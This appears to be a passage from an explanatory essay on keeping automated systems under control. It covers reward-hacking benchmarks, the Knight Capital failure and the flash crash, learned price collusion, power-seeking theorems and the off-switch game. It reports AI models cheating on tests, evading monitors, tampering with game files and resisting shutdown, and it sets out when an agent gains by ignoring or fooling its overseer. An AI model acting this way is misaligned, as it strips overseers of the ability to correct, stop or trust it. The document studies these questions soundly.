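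*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found much lower rates of cheating, from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models, on tasks where an honest solution was available. Every model cheated more on harder versions of the tasks, including two Claude models that had never cheated on the standard ones. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which developers had trained mainly by rewarding successful results, had the highest rate. A model built on the same base but trained mostly on examples cheated only 0.6% of the time. Their training also differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that pressure to score well matters more than how strange the underlying network is.

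A model that cheats once may also cheat again later in the same session. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played series of text games that contained a deliberate flaw, and those that exploited it once almost always did so again.

These tests differ too much to yield a single rate, and none of them includes the strongest models of late 2026. But closing loopholes can work. When Thaman hid files the models didn't need, protected the scoring program and checked each step, the average rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed almost as many tasks.

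Developers could instead penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, but METR shares Yudkowsky's concern that this would partly train the model to evade the monitor. Ofria's organisms similarly evolved to evade his test when he deleted those that failed it. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and then fixing them, as Dantzig did when he limited the bouillon.

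## Trading algorithms: speed, access and interaction

A trading program can place thousands of orders before anyone has read the first one, and its owner has to pay for whatever it buys. George and Anne Dantzig, by comparison, could read each computer-generated menu before dinner. In 2010 and 2012, people lost control of trading programs even though programmers had written them and their rules were simple.

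### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, received customers' orders and sent them to stock exchanges, often in smaller pieces. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS might send ten orders for 100 shares each.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated this program's failure on the morning of 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to 2003, when Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded for each customer and stopped when it reached the right number. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in SMARS. Nobody retested Power Peg after the change, so Knight didn't discover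 that it would no longer stop at the right number.

In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Setting the flag to "yes" would select the new scheme on a server with the new code, but would still start Power Peg on a server with the old code. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers that ran SMARS, and Knight did not require a second person to check.

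The scheme began on 1 August. At about 8:01 that morning, a Knight system started sending staff e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders for shares that the customers already had. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display the limit, and Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the trading. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, and Power Peg started on those too.

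In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight was left holding $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million a minute.

Power Peg was not a capable system, since it had lost the ability to count. Its code was also readable, and a programmer could have explained the fault to a customer in two sentences. The staff did not understand what was happening that morning, but with a quiet day to investigate they would probably have found the old code. They were short of time because the program was so fast. In rough terms:

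damage = damage per minute × minutes needed to notice, decide and act

A clerk who had lost count of a customer's shares might send one unnecessary order a minute, leaving the firm with 45 orders to sort out if his manager took 45 minutes to notice. The clerk would probably have wondered long before then why anyone wanted so many shares, so Power Peg's lack of common sense did contribute. But Knight's programmers knew that a program would lack this judgment, which is why they originally gave it a counter.

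A system can therefore be hard to control for reasons other than unfamiliarity, opacity and capability. Knight had given a faulty program direct access to the market and the authority to spend the firm's money, which made a small mistake very expensive. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the incident.

### The flash crash

Unlike the failure at Knight, which involved one broken program, the flash crash of 6 May 2010 may have happened without any broken program. The Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by nearly 1,000 points that day, then quickly recovered most of the loss. The SEC investigated with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates contracts on future prices. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes their report.

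Markets were already nervous about Greek government debt. At 2:32 in the afternoon, a fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, another index of US shares. The company used a program with a very simple rule:

rate of selling = 9% of the contracts that the whole market traded in the previous minute

The rule did not factor in price or how long the sale should take. This might have been reasonable on an ordinary day, because heavy trading often means there are many buyers.

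Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and avoid holding much at any time. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then started to sell. Few others wanted to buy, so the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with.

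The fund company's program responded to this trading by selling faster. Suppose the market's volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000 because the same contracts keep changing hands. The rule then raises the program's sales from 900 a minute to 2,700, even though no new buyers have arrived.

The E-mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in it for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, even though the fund company's program kept selling for about five more minutes.

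A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many firms had set their trading systems to pause after a large price movement so that staff could check what was happening. This was sensible for each firm, but so many paused or withdrew together that some shares had almost no buyers left. Firms that had to keep quoting a price had posted token offers to buy, some as low as one cent, which they never expected anyone to accept. Customers' orders to sell at any price were matched with those offers. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those shortly before, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

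### Who or what caused it

The joint report gave the fund company's program a leading role. On the day the report came out, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit".

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used records of every E-mini trade to compare 6 May with the three days before it. The 16 most active high-frequency trading accounts did not significantly change their pattern of trading as prices fell. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and slower traders in a similar business never held more than 1,500. Their programs could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 contracts without changing how they worked.

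That does not entirely clear the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues also report that these traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, while prices were falling further. Their usual behaviour may have done harm that day, even if it was normally harmless.

Other researchers disagree about how the fund company's program traded. The data firm Nanex argued that it only waited for buyers and never placed orders that would trade immediately. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price. They suggest that the crash became so severe because the usual link between the E-mini and a fund that follows the same index may have broken down.

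US authorities identified another possible contributor to the crash in 2015, when they charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. They accused him of placing large sell orders he intended to cancel, which made other traders think prices were about to fall. He pleaded guilty the following year, but it remains unclear how much his orders contributed to the crash.

Whichever account is right, inspecting the fund company's program would not have been enough to predict what happened, even though its rule fits on one line. An overseer would also have needed to know how other firms' programs would react to it, and how it would react to them. The case fits Barrett and colleagues' warning that a system can become dangerous while every component behaves as intended. This kind of failure isn't unique to machines, since crowds of people caused market panics long before computers,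 but those panics seldom developed in less than five minutes.

### Stopping trades without understanding them

Regulators responded with controls that mostly depend only on a program's orders or the resulting prices, not on its strategy. They did not ask firms to make their programs think more like people.

SEC Rule 15c3-5, which the agency adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. A broker's system must reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. It must also reject orders that would exceed a limit on the firm's or a customer's exposure. In outline, an order passes only if:

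current positions + orders still waiting + new order ≤ limit

With a limit of $2 million, positions of $1.5 million and $400,000 of waiting orders, a new order for $200,000 fails. The waiting orders count because they might all go through at once. Some trading groups at Knight had position limits, but those limits didn't count waiting orders.

The rule had applied for about a year at the time of Knight's accident. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied it but had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at the $2 million limit might have stopped them almost immediately. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

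Price limits work on the whole market. From June 2010, US exchanges paused trading in certain shares for five minutes if the price had moved 10% in the previous five. In 2013 they began replacing these pauses with price bands, which for most large companies' shares extend 5% either side of the recent average price during most of the day. If the average is $100, nobody can sell at $94, let alone at one cent. If the price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

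Since January 2018, the European Union has also required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders on every exchange they use. The firms must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader sent each order. A kill function can't undo completed trades, though. Assuming Knight's positions grew steadily, stopping its orders after one minute would still have left it with about $150 million of unwanted positions, rather than $6.65 billion.

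Like an off switch, these controls do not need a separate response to each kind of fault, so they avoid the problem of requisite variety. They also work on programs that nobody understands. A $2 million limit would stop a neural network as effectively as it would stop Power Peg, provided the network could not change the limit or trade through another account.

An error at Citigroup in May 2022 shows the difference between controls that stop an order and controls that only warn about it. A trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of this and let the rest through to a program designed to sell it gradually. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had also seen a pop-up list of warnings but could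 dismiss it without scrolling through them all, much as Knight's staff had ignored their 97 e-mails.

Pauses can themselves cause problems. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in fewer than 500 shares and funds. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, which traders struggled to price when some of those shares were not trading. Some traders stayed away, and the prices of a number of funds fell well below the value of their holdings. Traders who expect a pause may also rush to sell before it starts, which makes the pause more likely.

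Price bands would not have helped much with Knight's mistaken trades either. Prices moved by more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks involved, so a 10% threshold would have missed most of them. A program can do a lot of damage at normal prices, and if its orders are also of normal size, even a good pre-trade limit will let them through.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. If their owners meet and agree to raise prices, they break the law in most countries. But the owners may also keep prices high without communicating, if each learns that the other matches price cuts. Lawyers call this tacit collusion, and it is usually legal under competition law.

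*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple programs could learn to collude. In the main experiment, two simulated firms sold similar products. In each period, each firm's program chose one of 15 prices, with only the two firms' prices from the previous period as input. The programs started with no information about how the market worked and had no way to communicate.

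Each program kept a table with a score for every price it could choose after every pair of previous prices. There are 15 × 15 = 225 such pairs, so the table had 3,375 scores. After each period, the program updated the score it had just used:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score available next period)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ sets how much weight later profits get. If α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, and the old score and the best next score are both 100, a profit of 10 makes the new score 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (10 + 0.95 × 100), or 100.75.

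At first the programs chose prices at random. They gradually switched to the prices with the highest scores, until they hardly experimented at all. The researchers then measured how far profits had risen above the competitive level:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If competing firms would earn 20 each and firms acting as a monopoly would earn 30 each, a firm that earns 28.50 has a profit gain of 85%. The average gain in the main example was 85%. It stayed between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning speeds and amounts of experimentation, but fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

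High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete. To rule this out, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and then both gradually returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods. After a cut from a price of 1.78, for example, the other program typically dropped to about 1.54. In more than 95% of cases, this punishment made the original cut unprofitable.

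After a small price cut, both programs lowered their prices further in the next period before raising them again. This pattern fits punishment better than a simple drift back to their usual prices. When the programs had no memory, and so couldn't punish a cut, prices stayed close to the competitive level.

The researchers could look up what each program would do after any pair of prices, but they still found the strategies hard to describe because the details varied from run to run and followed no obvious pattern. People can likewise inspect a chess endgame tablebase completely without finding much explanation in it.

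The programs learned very slowly, taking an average of 850,000 periods to settle down with middling settings. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need 97 years to complete that many periods. However, prices began to rise much earlier in the simulations, and a firm could train its program on simulated customers first. Profit gains fell below 60% when a competitor entered and left the market at random. The experiment shows that such programs can learn to collude, but it provides little evidence of how often they do so in real markets.

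### Collusion by intelligence or by mistake

Financial markets are noisier than the market in that experiment. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates traders who know what an asset is really worth and use similar learning programs to decide how much to buy or sell. If they all buy a cheap asset heavily, its price jumps and they lose most of their profit. They would make more if everyone held back, but each could then gain by buying a little extra.

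The programs learned to hold back in two ways. When there was little random trading by others and many investors ignored news about the asset's value, prices showed fairly clearly how aggressively the programs had traded. The programs then traded cautiously after a moderate price movement and aggressively after a large one, which punished any program that had not held back. Economists described this kind of strategy in the 1980s for firms that sell goods, and Dou and colleagues show mathematically that it could also work for fully rational traders in these conditions.

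When prices were too noisy for that, the programs held back because of a flaw in how they learned. A program that lost heavily on one aggressive trade tended to stop trading aggressively, so it didn't find out that the loss was bad luck. It kept repeating trades that had gone unusually well until their scores became realistic. Aggressive trades have the most variable results, so the programs dropped too many of them. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", but it raised the programs' profits.

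A remedy for one kind of collusion could make the other worse. More random trading makes the punishment strategy harder to sustain but strengthens the learning flaw. A regulator would need to know which kind it faced, so some understanding of the programs is useful here, unlike with a spending limit.

### A law that looks for an agreement

Investigators enforcing US competition law mainly look for communication or evidence of shared intent, because people usually have to talk to each other to keep a cartel going. They can search for e-mails or persuade one member to inform on the others. The programs in these experiments made no agreement, so investigators would find no such evidence.

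Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion because the word implies a secret agreement, and the researchers say there isn't one. Even Calvano and colleagues would not use the word for profits that came only from a failure to learn properly. But customers pay the same high price whatever it is called, and renaming it would not help a regulator decide what to do about it.

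Dou and colleagues note that Gary Gensler, as SEC chair, said machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading systems might facilitate collusion without their human managers intending it or knowing about it.

New laws have so far focused on an easier problem, in which competitors share a pricing program. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or from coercing others into adopting the algorithm's prices. It could apply to landlords who agree to let one company's software set their rents, but probably not to firms whose programs separately learned to punish each other's price cuts.

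This is the clearest case in finance of non-humanlike behaviour causing a problem for control. The law relies on an assumption about how people collude, but the programs can achieve the same result in a different way. Spending limits and price bands don't help, because every order is an ordinary size and prices stay steady. The firms could switch the programs off at any time, but they have no reason to, and perhaps nobody else knows that they should.

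Programs are also easier to test than people. With copies of two firms' programs and a realistic simulation of their market, a regulator could spend an afternoon cutting one firm's price a thousand times, under identical conditions, to see how the other firm's program reacts. It couldn't do that with two petrol station owners. The regulator would also have to compare the firms' profits with those of firms that really competed, because programs that had only learned not to undercut rivals would not retaliate against a price cut, and the test would miss them.

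## Capability: agents whose plans their overseers cannot check

The pricing programs that learned to punish price cuts based their decisions on only two prices. They had no representation of a regulator, so a regulator could repeat the same test on them a thousand times without their recognizing it as a test. A more general agent might work out that an overseer was testing it and what the overseer would do with the results. If it also had a goal that the overseer's decision could help or hinder, it would take the overseer into account when planning.

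### Why a chess engine makes no plans for its owner

Stockfish searches only legal chess moves and the positions they lead to. Those positions do not include the person who might close the program, so even a version that searched a thousand times further could not find a move that made that person less likely to close it.

An agent that can use a computer and knows about people has many more options. If its goal is to win at chess, it could change the file that stores the position, much as some language models tampered with their games. Knowledge alone would not have this effect, because a model that has only learned to continue text can describe a man switching off a computer without preferring that he leave it on.

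A builder has both the knowledge and the goal. If he knows the couple inspect his work on Fridays and wants to finish early, he can do careless wiring on Monday and plaster over it by Thursday. He can do this without being cleverer than they are, but the more he understands about them and about wiring, the more options like this he has.

### Three claims about checking

Items 28 to 30 of MIRI's list, *AGI Ruin*, concern an AI that is smarter than its overseers in the domain where it works. According to item 28, the overseers cannot think of all the options the AI considers. According to item 29, they cannot tell from an output whether its consequences will be good, because outputs take effect in the real world, which people only partly understand.

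Item 30 is about what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, something big enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. He argues that people need an AI for this only because they can't work out how to do it themselves. Any plan that succeeds must therefore use facts that the AI knows and they don't, so they can't trace all its effects before carrying it out. He adds that they couldn't trace all the effects of a plan even if it came from a human of their own intelligence who was trying to fool them.

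Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A six-digit lock has a million combinations, but anyone can test one in seconds without having thought of it first. Item 28 is true of such tasks but matters little, because the test works on every possible answer. Computer-checked proofs are an impressive example.

Item 29 is harder to answer, because a test covers only the effects somebody thought to test for. Around 1930, engineers wanted a gas for refrigerators that would neither poison people nor catch fire, and chlorofluorocarbons passed both tests. Chemists did not work out until the 1970s that these gases could damage the ozone layer.

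The inventors of those gases did not want to harm the ozone layer. Suppose one in 1,000 of the gases that pass the tests has a serious hidden flaw. A chemist who is unaware of the flaw and picks one of these gases at random has a 0.1% chance of choosing a flawed one. An agent that could recognise the flaw and had a use for it could choose a flawed gas every time, so the same tests would provide almost no protection against it.

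People can sometimes test a plan without understanding it, though. In item 36, which is about how a superintelligence might defeat people, Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could not tell from the design why the air comes out cold, and he expects a superintelligence's strategies to be just as baffling. But they could switch on the machine and feel the cold air. People can often test an unfamiliar plan, such as growing a new crop or running a warehouse differently, by trying it on a small scale or by carrying it out in stages and stopping if something goes wrong. They can't do this with a plan that has to work everywhere at once and that nobody can reverse, which might be true of a pivotal act.

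Item 30 therefore doesn't show that overseers can never check useful plans. Yudkowsky would reply that checkable plans are too weak to prevent another developer from building a dangerous AI a few months later. That claim is about competition between developers, and it could be true even if checking worked well for most jobs people want done.

### Why different goals can lead to the same steps

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed that an agent might want to get round its overseer because self-preservation helps with almost any goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

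In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) divided the idea into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help achieve so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

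A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off if it chooses actions by their results and knows that it can't deliver coffee once it is off. It doesn't have to fear death or enjoy being in charge, although critics have suspected people who make this argument of projecting human drives onto machines. The argument applies equally to a robot that thinks like a person and one that doesn't.

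Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made part of the argument precise. They considered an agent that moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward R in each. They defined the power of a state s as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and γ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, so the power of that state is the average of a single reward, or 0.5. Now suppose a corridor leads to two rooms, and the agent can stay in either. The corridor's power is the average of the better of two rewards, or about 0.67. With nine rooms,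 it is 0.9.

This affects shutdown. Suppose a robot must end up either switched off or in one of nine rooms, and its reward depends only on which of these ten outcomes it reaches. If we assign ten different rewards to the outcomes in every possible order, being switched off gets the highest reward in a tenth of the arrangements. In the rest, the best policy is to avoid being switched off.

Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind. If one choice leads to a set of options that includes a copy of everything another choice offers, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the first choice. They give the example of Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player. For most possible reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward over a very long game will avoid dying immediately, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's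 real score.

These results apply to agents that see the whole state and always act optimally, which real systems don't. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the assumption of optimality and showed that many kinds of decision-maker have similar tendencies if changing some setting can redirect them from one outcome to another. The earlier paper also conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense.

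### What the theorems leave open

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorems fall well short of predicting a catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI might likewise find power useful but not worth the harm of taking it. Carlsmith's AI, which refuses certain actions whatever they would achieve, could also turn down power that would be useful to it.

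Thorstad also objects to counting arrangements of rewards. Suppose designers replace the robot's "off" state with what he calls Dreamland, a network of 100 connected states that the robot can never leave and where it can only count sheep. By the same counting, the robot's best state would be in Dreamland in 100 out of 109 arrangements. If this counting predicts what the robot would do, designers have an easy way to make AI harmless. But a sensible robot might find one sheep-counting state much like another, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to its behavior.

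His last objection is that training does not assign rewards at random. There are many ways to harm an old woman crossing the road and few ways to help her, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. One has to know something about an agent's training to predict what it will do.

This seems right, although Thorstad is too reassured by how well language models understand morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave good reasons. But METR's tests of o3 showed that a model can correctly state what its user wants and still do something else.

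In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the thesis. He shows that some kinds of power are useful to agents with randomly chosen goals, but that agents with different goals may want different kinds. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each.

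An agent that is happy with three of the four outcomes should choose the first option, because it guarantees a good result and the second option gives only a 5 in 6 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second option, which gives it a 1 in 2 chance instead of 1 in 3. Without knowing the agent's goal, we can't say which option gives it more power.

The exception is an agent that could bring about any outcome it liked. Tarsney points out that no position could be better than having this much power for an agent that maximises its expected score, whatever it wants. Such an agent might take large risks to get that power, unless it already expected to do well without it. So the thesis predicts most about agents that have a good chance of near-total power, and much less about agents that many others can resist.

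Other philosophers have questioned particular steps in the argument. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that agents with random desires would tend to leave less to chance and to protect their current desires. Helena Ward and Jen Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that a rational agent must preserve its goals.

Evidence from current models supports the modest version of the thesis. By late 2025 some models had resisted shutdown in tests, often to finish a task, like the coffee robot. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude model attacked a real software project. These cases show that AI agents sometimes override people's wishes in pursuit of an assigned goal. They are much weaker evidence that any model aims to gain lasting power over people. Tests that researchers design to provoke such behaviour also can't show how common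 it is in ordinary use.

### When a robot has a reason to let someone switch it off

An agent that takes its overseer into account when planning might also find that it does better by listening to her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims only to do what is good for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off.

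Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 0.8 chance of being worth 10 to her and a 0.2 chance of costing her 20. Being switched off is worth 0. On average, the choices are worth:

- acting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- switching itself off: 0
- asking a human who never makes mistakes: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Asking the overseer is the robot's best option because she will stop the plan only if it's bad for her. The robot treats her decision as information about what she wants, so it needs no separate reason to value its off switch.

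Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e. She then allows a good plan with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so asking is worth:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if e is less than a third. If she is wrong more often than that, a robot whose only goal is her welfare will do better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

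A fixed error rate is a simplification, because in the original off-switch model the human makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of mistakes and any beliefs the robot might have.

A robot that is certain of its plan's value also has no reason to ask. If it is sure the plan is worth 10, it expects 10 from acting and 10 × (1 − e) from asking, so it gains nothing by asking a perfect overseer and loses by asking a fallible one. If it is wrong about what its overseer wants, it will not find out, because it will not ask.

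Greater ability can bring a robot closer to this point. If it studies her until it is 99% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1e. The robot then does better by asking only if she is wrong less than about 2% of the time. Designers could keep it less sure than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many possible actions.

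An AI may also have good reason not to ask if it knows things that the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant with some code that will delete unwanted files. The human knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely:

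| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best response is to approve only when she has the new version, and the average result is 1. If it runs code for the old version without asking and asks only about code for the new version, the average rises to 1.75. Under the best policy, the assistant runs code without asking half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational and the assistant wants exactly what she wants.

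The problem would disappear if the assistant could tell her everything it knew. It could easily do so here, but a very capable agent might know far more than she could take in. Garber and colleagues also show that partial remedies, such as giving the human more information or letting the two exchange a few messages, sometimes make the assistant defer to her less under the best policy.

### What unfamiliarity adds

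Unfamiliarity matters in the off-switch game because an overseer who misreads a system will make more mistakes about when to stop it. The errors of the students who watched spaceships land give a rough idea of how large this effect is. The students misjudged 30% of the human pilot's good landings and 34% of the human pilot's crashes, compared with 38% and 46% of the neural network's.

Suppose an overseer made mistakes at these rates about the robot's plan. If she read the robot as well as the students read the human pilot, asking her would be worth 8 × 0.70 − 4 × 0.34, or about 4.2, slightly more than acting at once. If she read it only as well as they read the network, asking would be worth 8 × 0.62 − 4 × 0.46, or about 3.1, and the robot would do better to act without asking.

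The students were watching a game and had no switch to press, so these numbers only illustrate how unfamiliarity can weaken control even when the agent shares the overseer's goals. Practice with feedback would probably reduce her mistakes, unless she lacked the concepts to understand the agent's proposals.

### Humans who work for ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer explores this possibility through seven short fictional memoirs by humans who serve ants. He assumes that the humans obey, but the ants can only ask for things they have concepts for.

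In the first scenario, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters. When a disease strikes, they do nothing useful, because nobody asked them to study disease. In the second, the humans have more freedom and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them next to the colonies. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they have no concept of a farm.

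The fifth memoir comes closest to describing a rule that an overseer must understand every action. The humans have identified a deadly fungus, but they may do only things that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, which helps a little, but they may not make a fungicide, and many colonies die. According to item 30, an overseer who insists on plans she can follow will incur this kind of loss.

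In the seventh memoir, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics. It decides to send some of them through space at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand it would no longer be much like an ant.

An off switch would not help the ants much either. If the humans asked them to approve the fungicide, the ants could only guess, so e would be a half. With the payoffs from the off-switch game, asking would be worth 2 and acting at once 4, so humans devoted to the ants would stop asking.

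The gap in concepts is wider here than in the earlier examples. The couple and their builder share nearly all the concepts they need. The people shown an air conditioner lack the concept of a refrigerant, but a patient teacher could explain it to them, whereas nobody could explain it to an ant.

### Whether great ability must be strange

A system could be much more capable than any person while using only concepts that people already have. If an employer had ten thousand good accountants who never slept and shared everything they learned, he could understand any page of their work but could not read all of it, and they could hide something from him in the pages he didn't read. They would be hard to oversee because of the amount of work and how well they knew his habits, and studying how accountants think would not solve that.

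Conitzer accepts that dangerous AI might be far better than people at some things, such as engineering, while understanding the world less well in other ways. Its relation to people would then be less like that of humans to ants. He finds this uneven ability more realistic than AI becoming only slightly smarter than people at everything. He also doubts that people could learn to understand whatever a superintelligence understood, and points out that they still find quantum physics unintuitive after a century.

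The example of the accountants is only part of the explanation, though. A system that solves previously unsolved problems will sometimes need new ideas, as AlphaZero did in chess. Grandmasters who studied those ideas learned some of them, so teaching closed part of the gap in understanding. How much of the gap can be closed probably depends on how far ahead the system is. Great ability therefore makes it likely that at least a system's plans will be somewhat unfamiliar, but it doesn't require strange goals. For example, the humans in the fifth memoir want the colony to survive, as any ant would.

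Minai expects general agents to be unfamiliar for a different reason. They will have different bodies or none, face different dangers, and be able to copy and modify their own minds, so they may live in "worlds completely different from those of any animal". Even a fairly stupid robot could have most of these differences, so designers might be able to reduce them without making agents less capable. Minai proposes building agents that work more like animals and people, so that they and humans can understand each other better. This would reduce an overseer's mistakes about the agent, but also the agent's mistakes about the overseer.

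## Where human-likeness helps control and where it hurts

An agent that makes fewer mistakes about its overseer can serve her better, but it can also fool her more easily. The builder, for example, could more easily fool the couple if he knew they inspected his work on Fridays.

His knowledge of the couple is a human model, meaning a system's internal model of how people think, judge and react. A system can have one without resembling a person, as when a supermarket's sales forecasts model its customers but are otherwise nothing like them. A system can also resemble people in some way without having a human model. For example, an image network might group animals much as people do but contain no information about the people who will check its answers.

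### Designs that look good

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urge safety researchers to put more effort into powerful AI that works without human models. They imagine asking an AGI to design the public transport for a new city. Its developers first run it in isolation on data from an invented city, then on data from much stranger cities. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and figures. Kumar and Garrabrant ask whether the developers should now use the system for the real city.

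Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends partly on whether the system models people. If it doesn't, it can't aim for the developers' approval, so a design that looks good to them probably is good. A system that does model people may have made the design look good by fitting it to their judgement.

Suppose 60% of a system's designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 designs, they approve 54 good ones and 4 bad ones, so an approved design is good 93% of the time. Now suppose the system has learned what the inspectors look for, and they approve 90% of its bad designs too. The inspectors then approve 54 good designs and 36 bad ones, so an approved design is good only 60% of the time, the same as an uninspected one.

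Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a pupil who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. The better he gets at past papers, the less his mark measures what he knows. They admit that leaving out the human model doesn't fully solve the problem. If developers keep adjusting a system until its designs look right, they may select a version that fools them. Ofria's digital organisms, for example, evolved to pass his tests without any model of him. But developers adjust a system only now and then, whereas a system with a human model could predict whether they would approve each design it considers.

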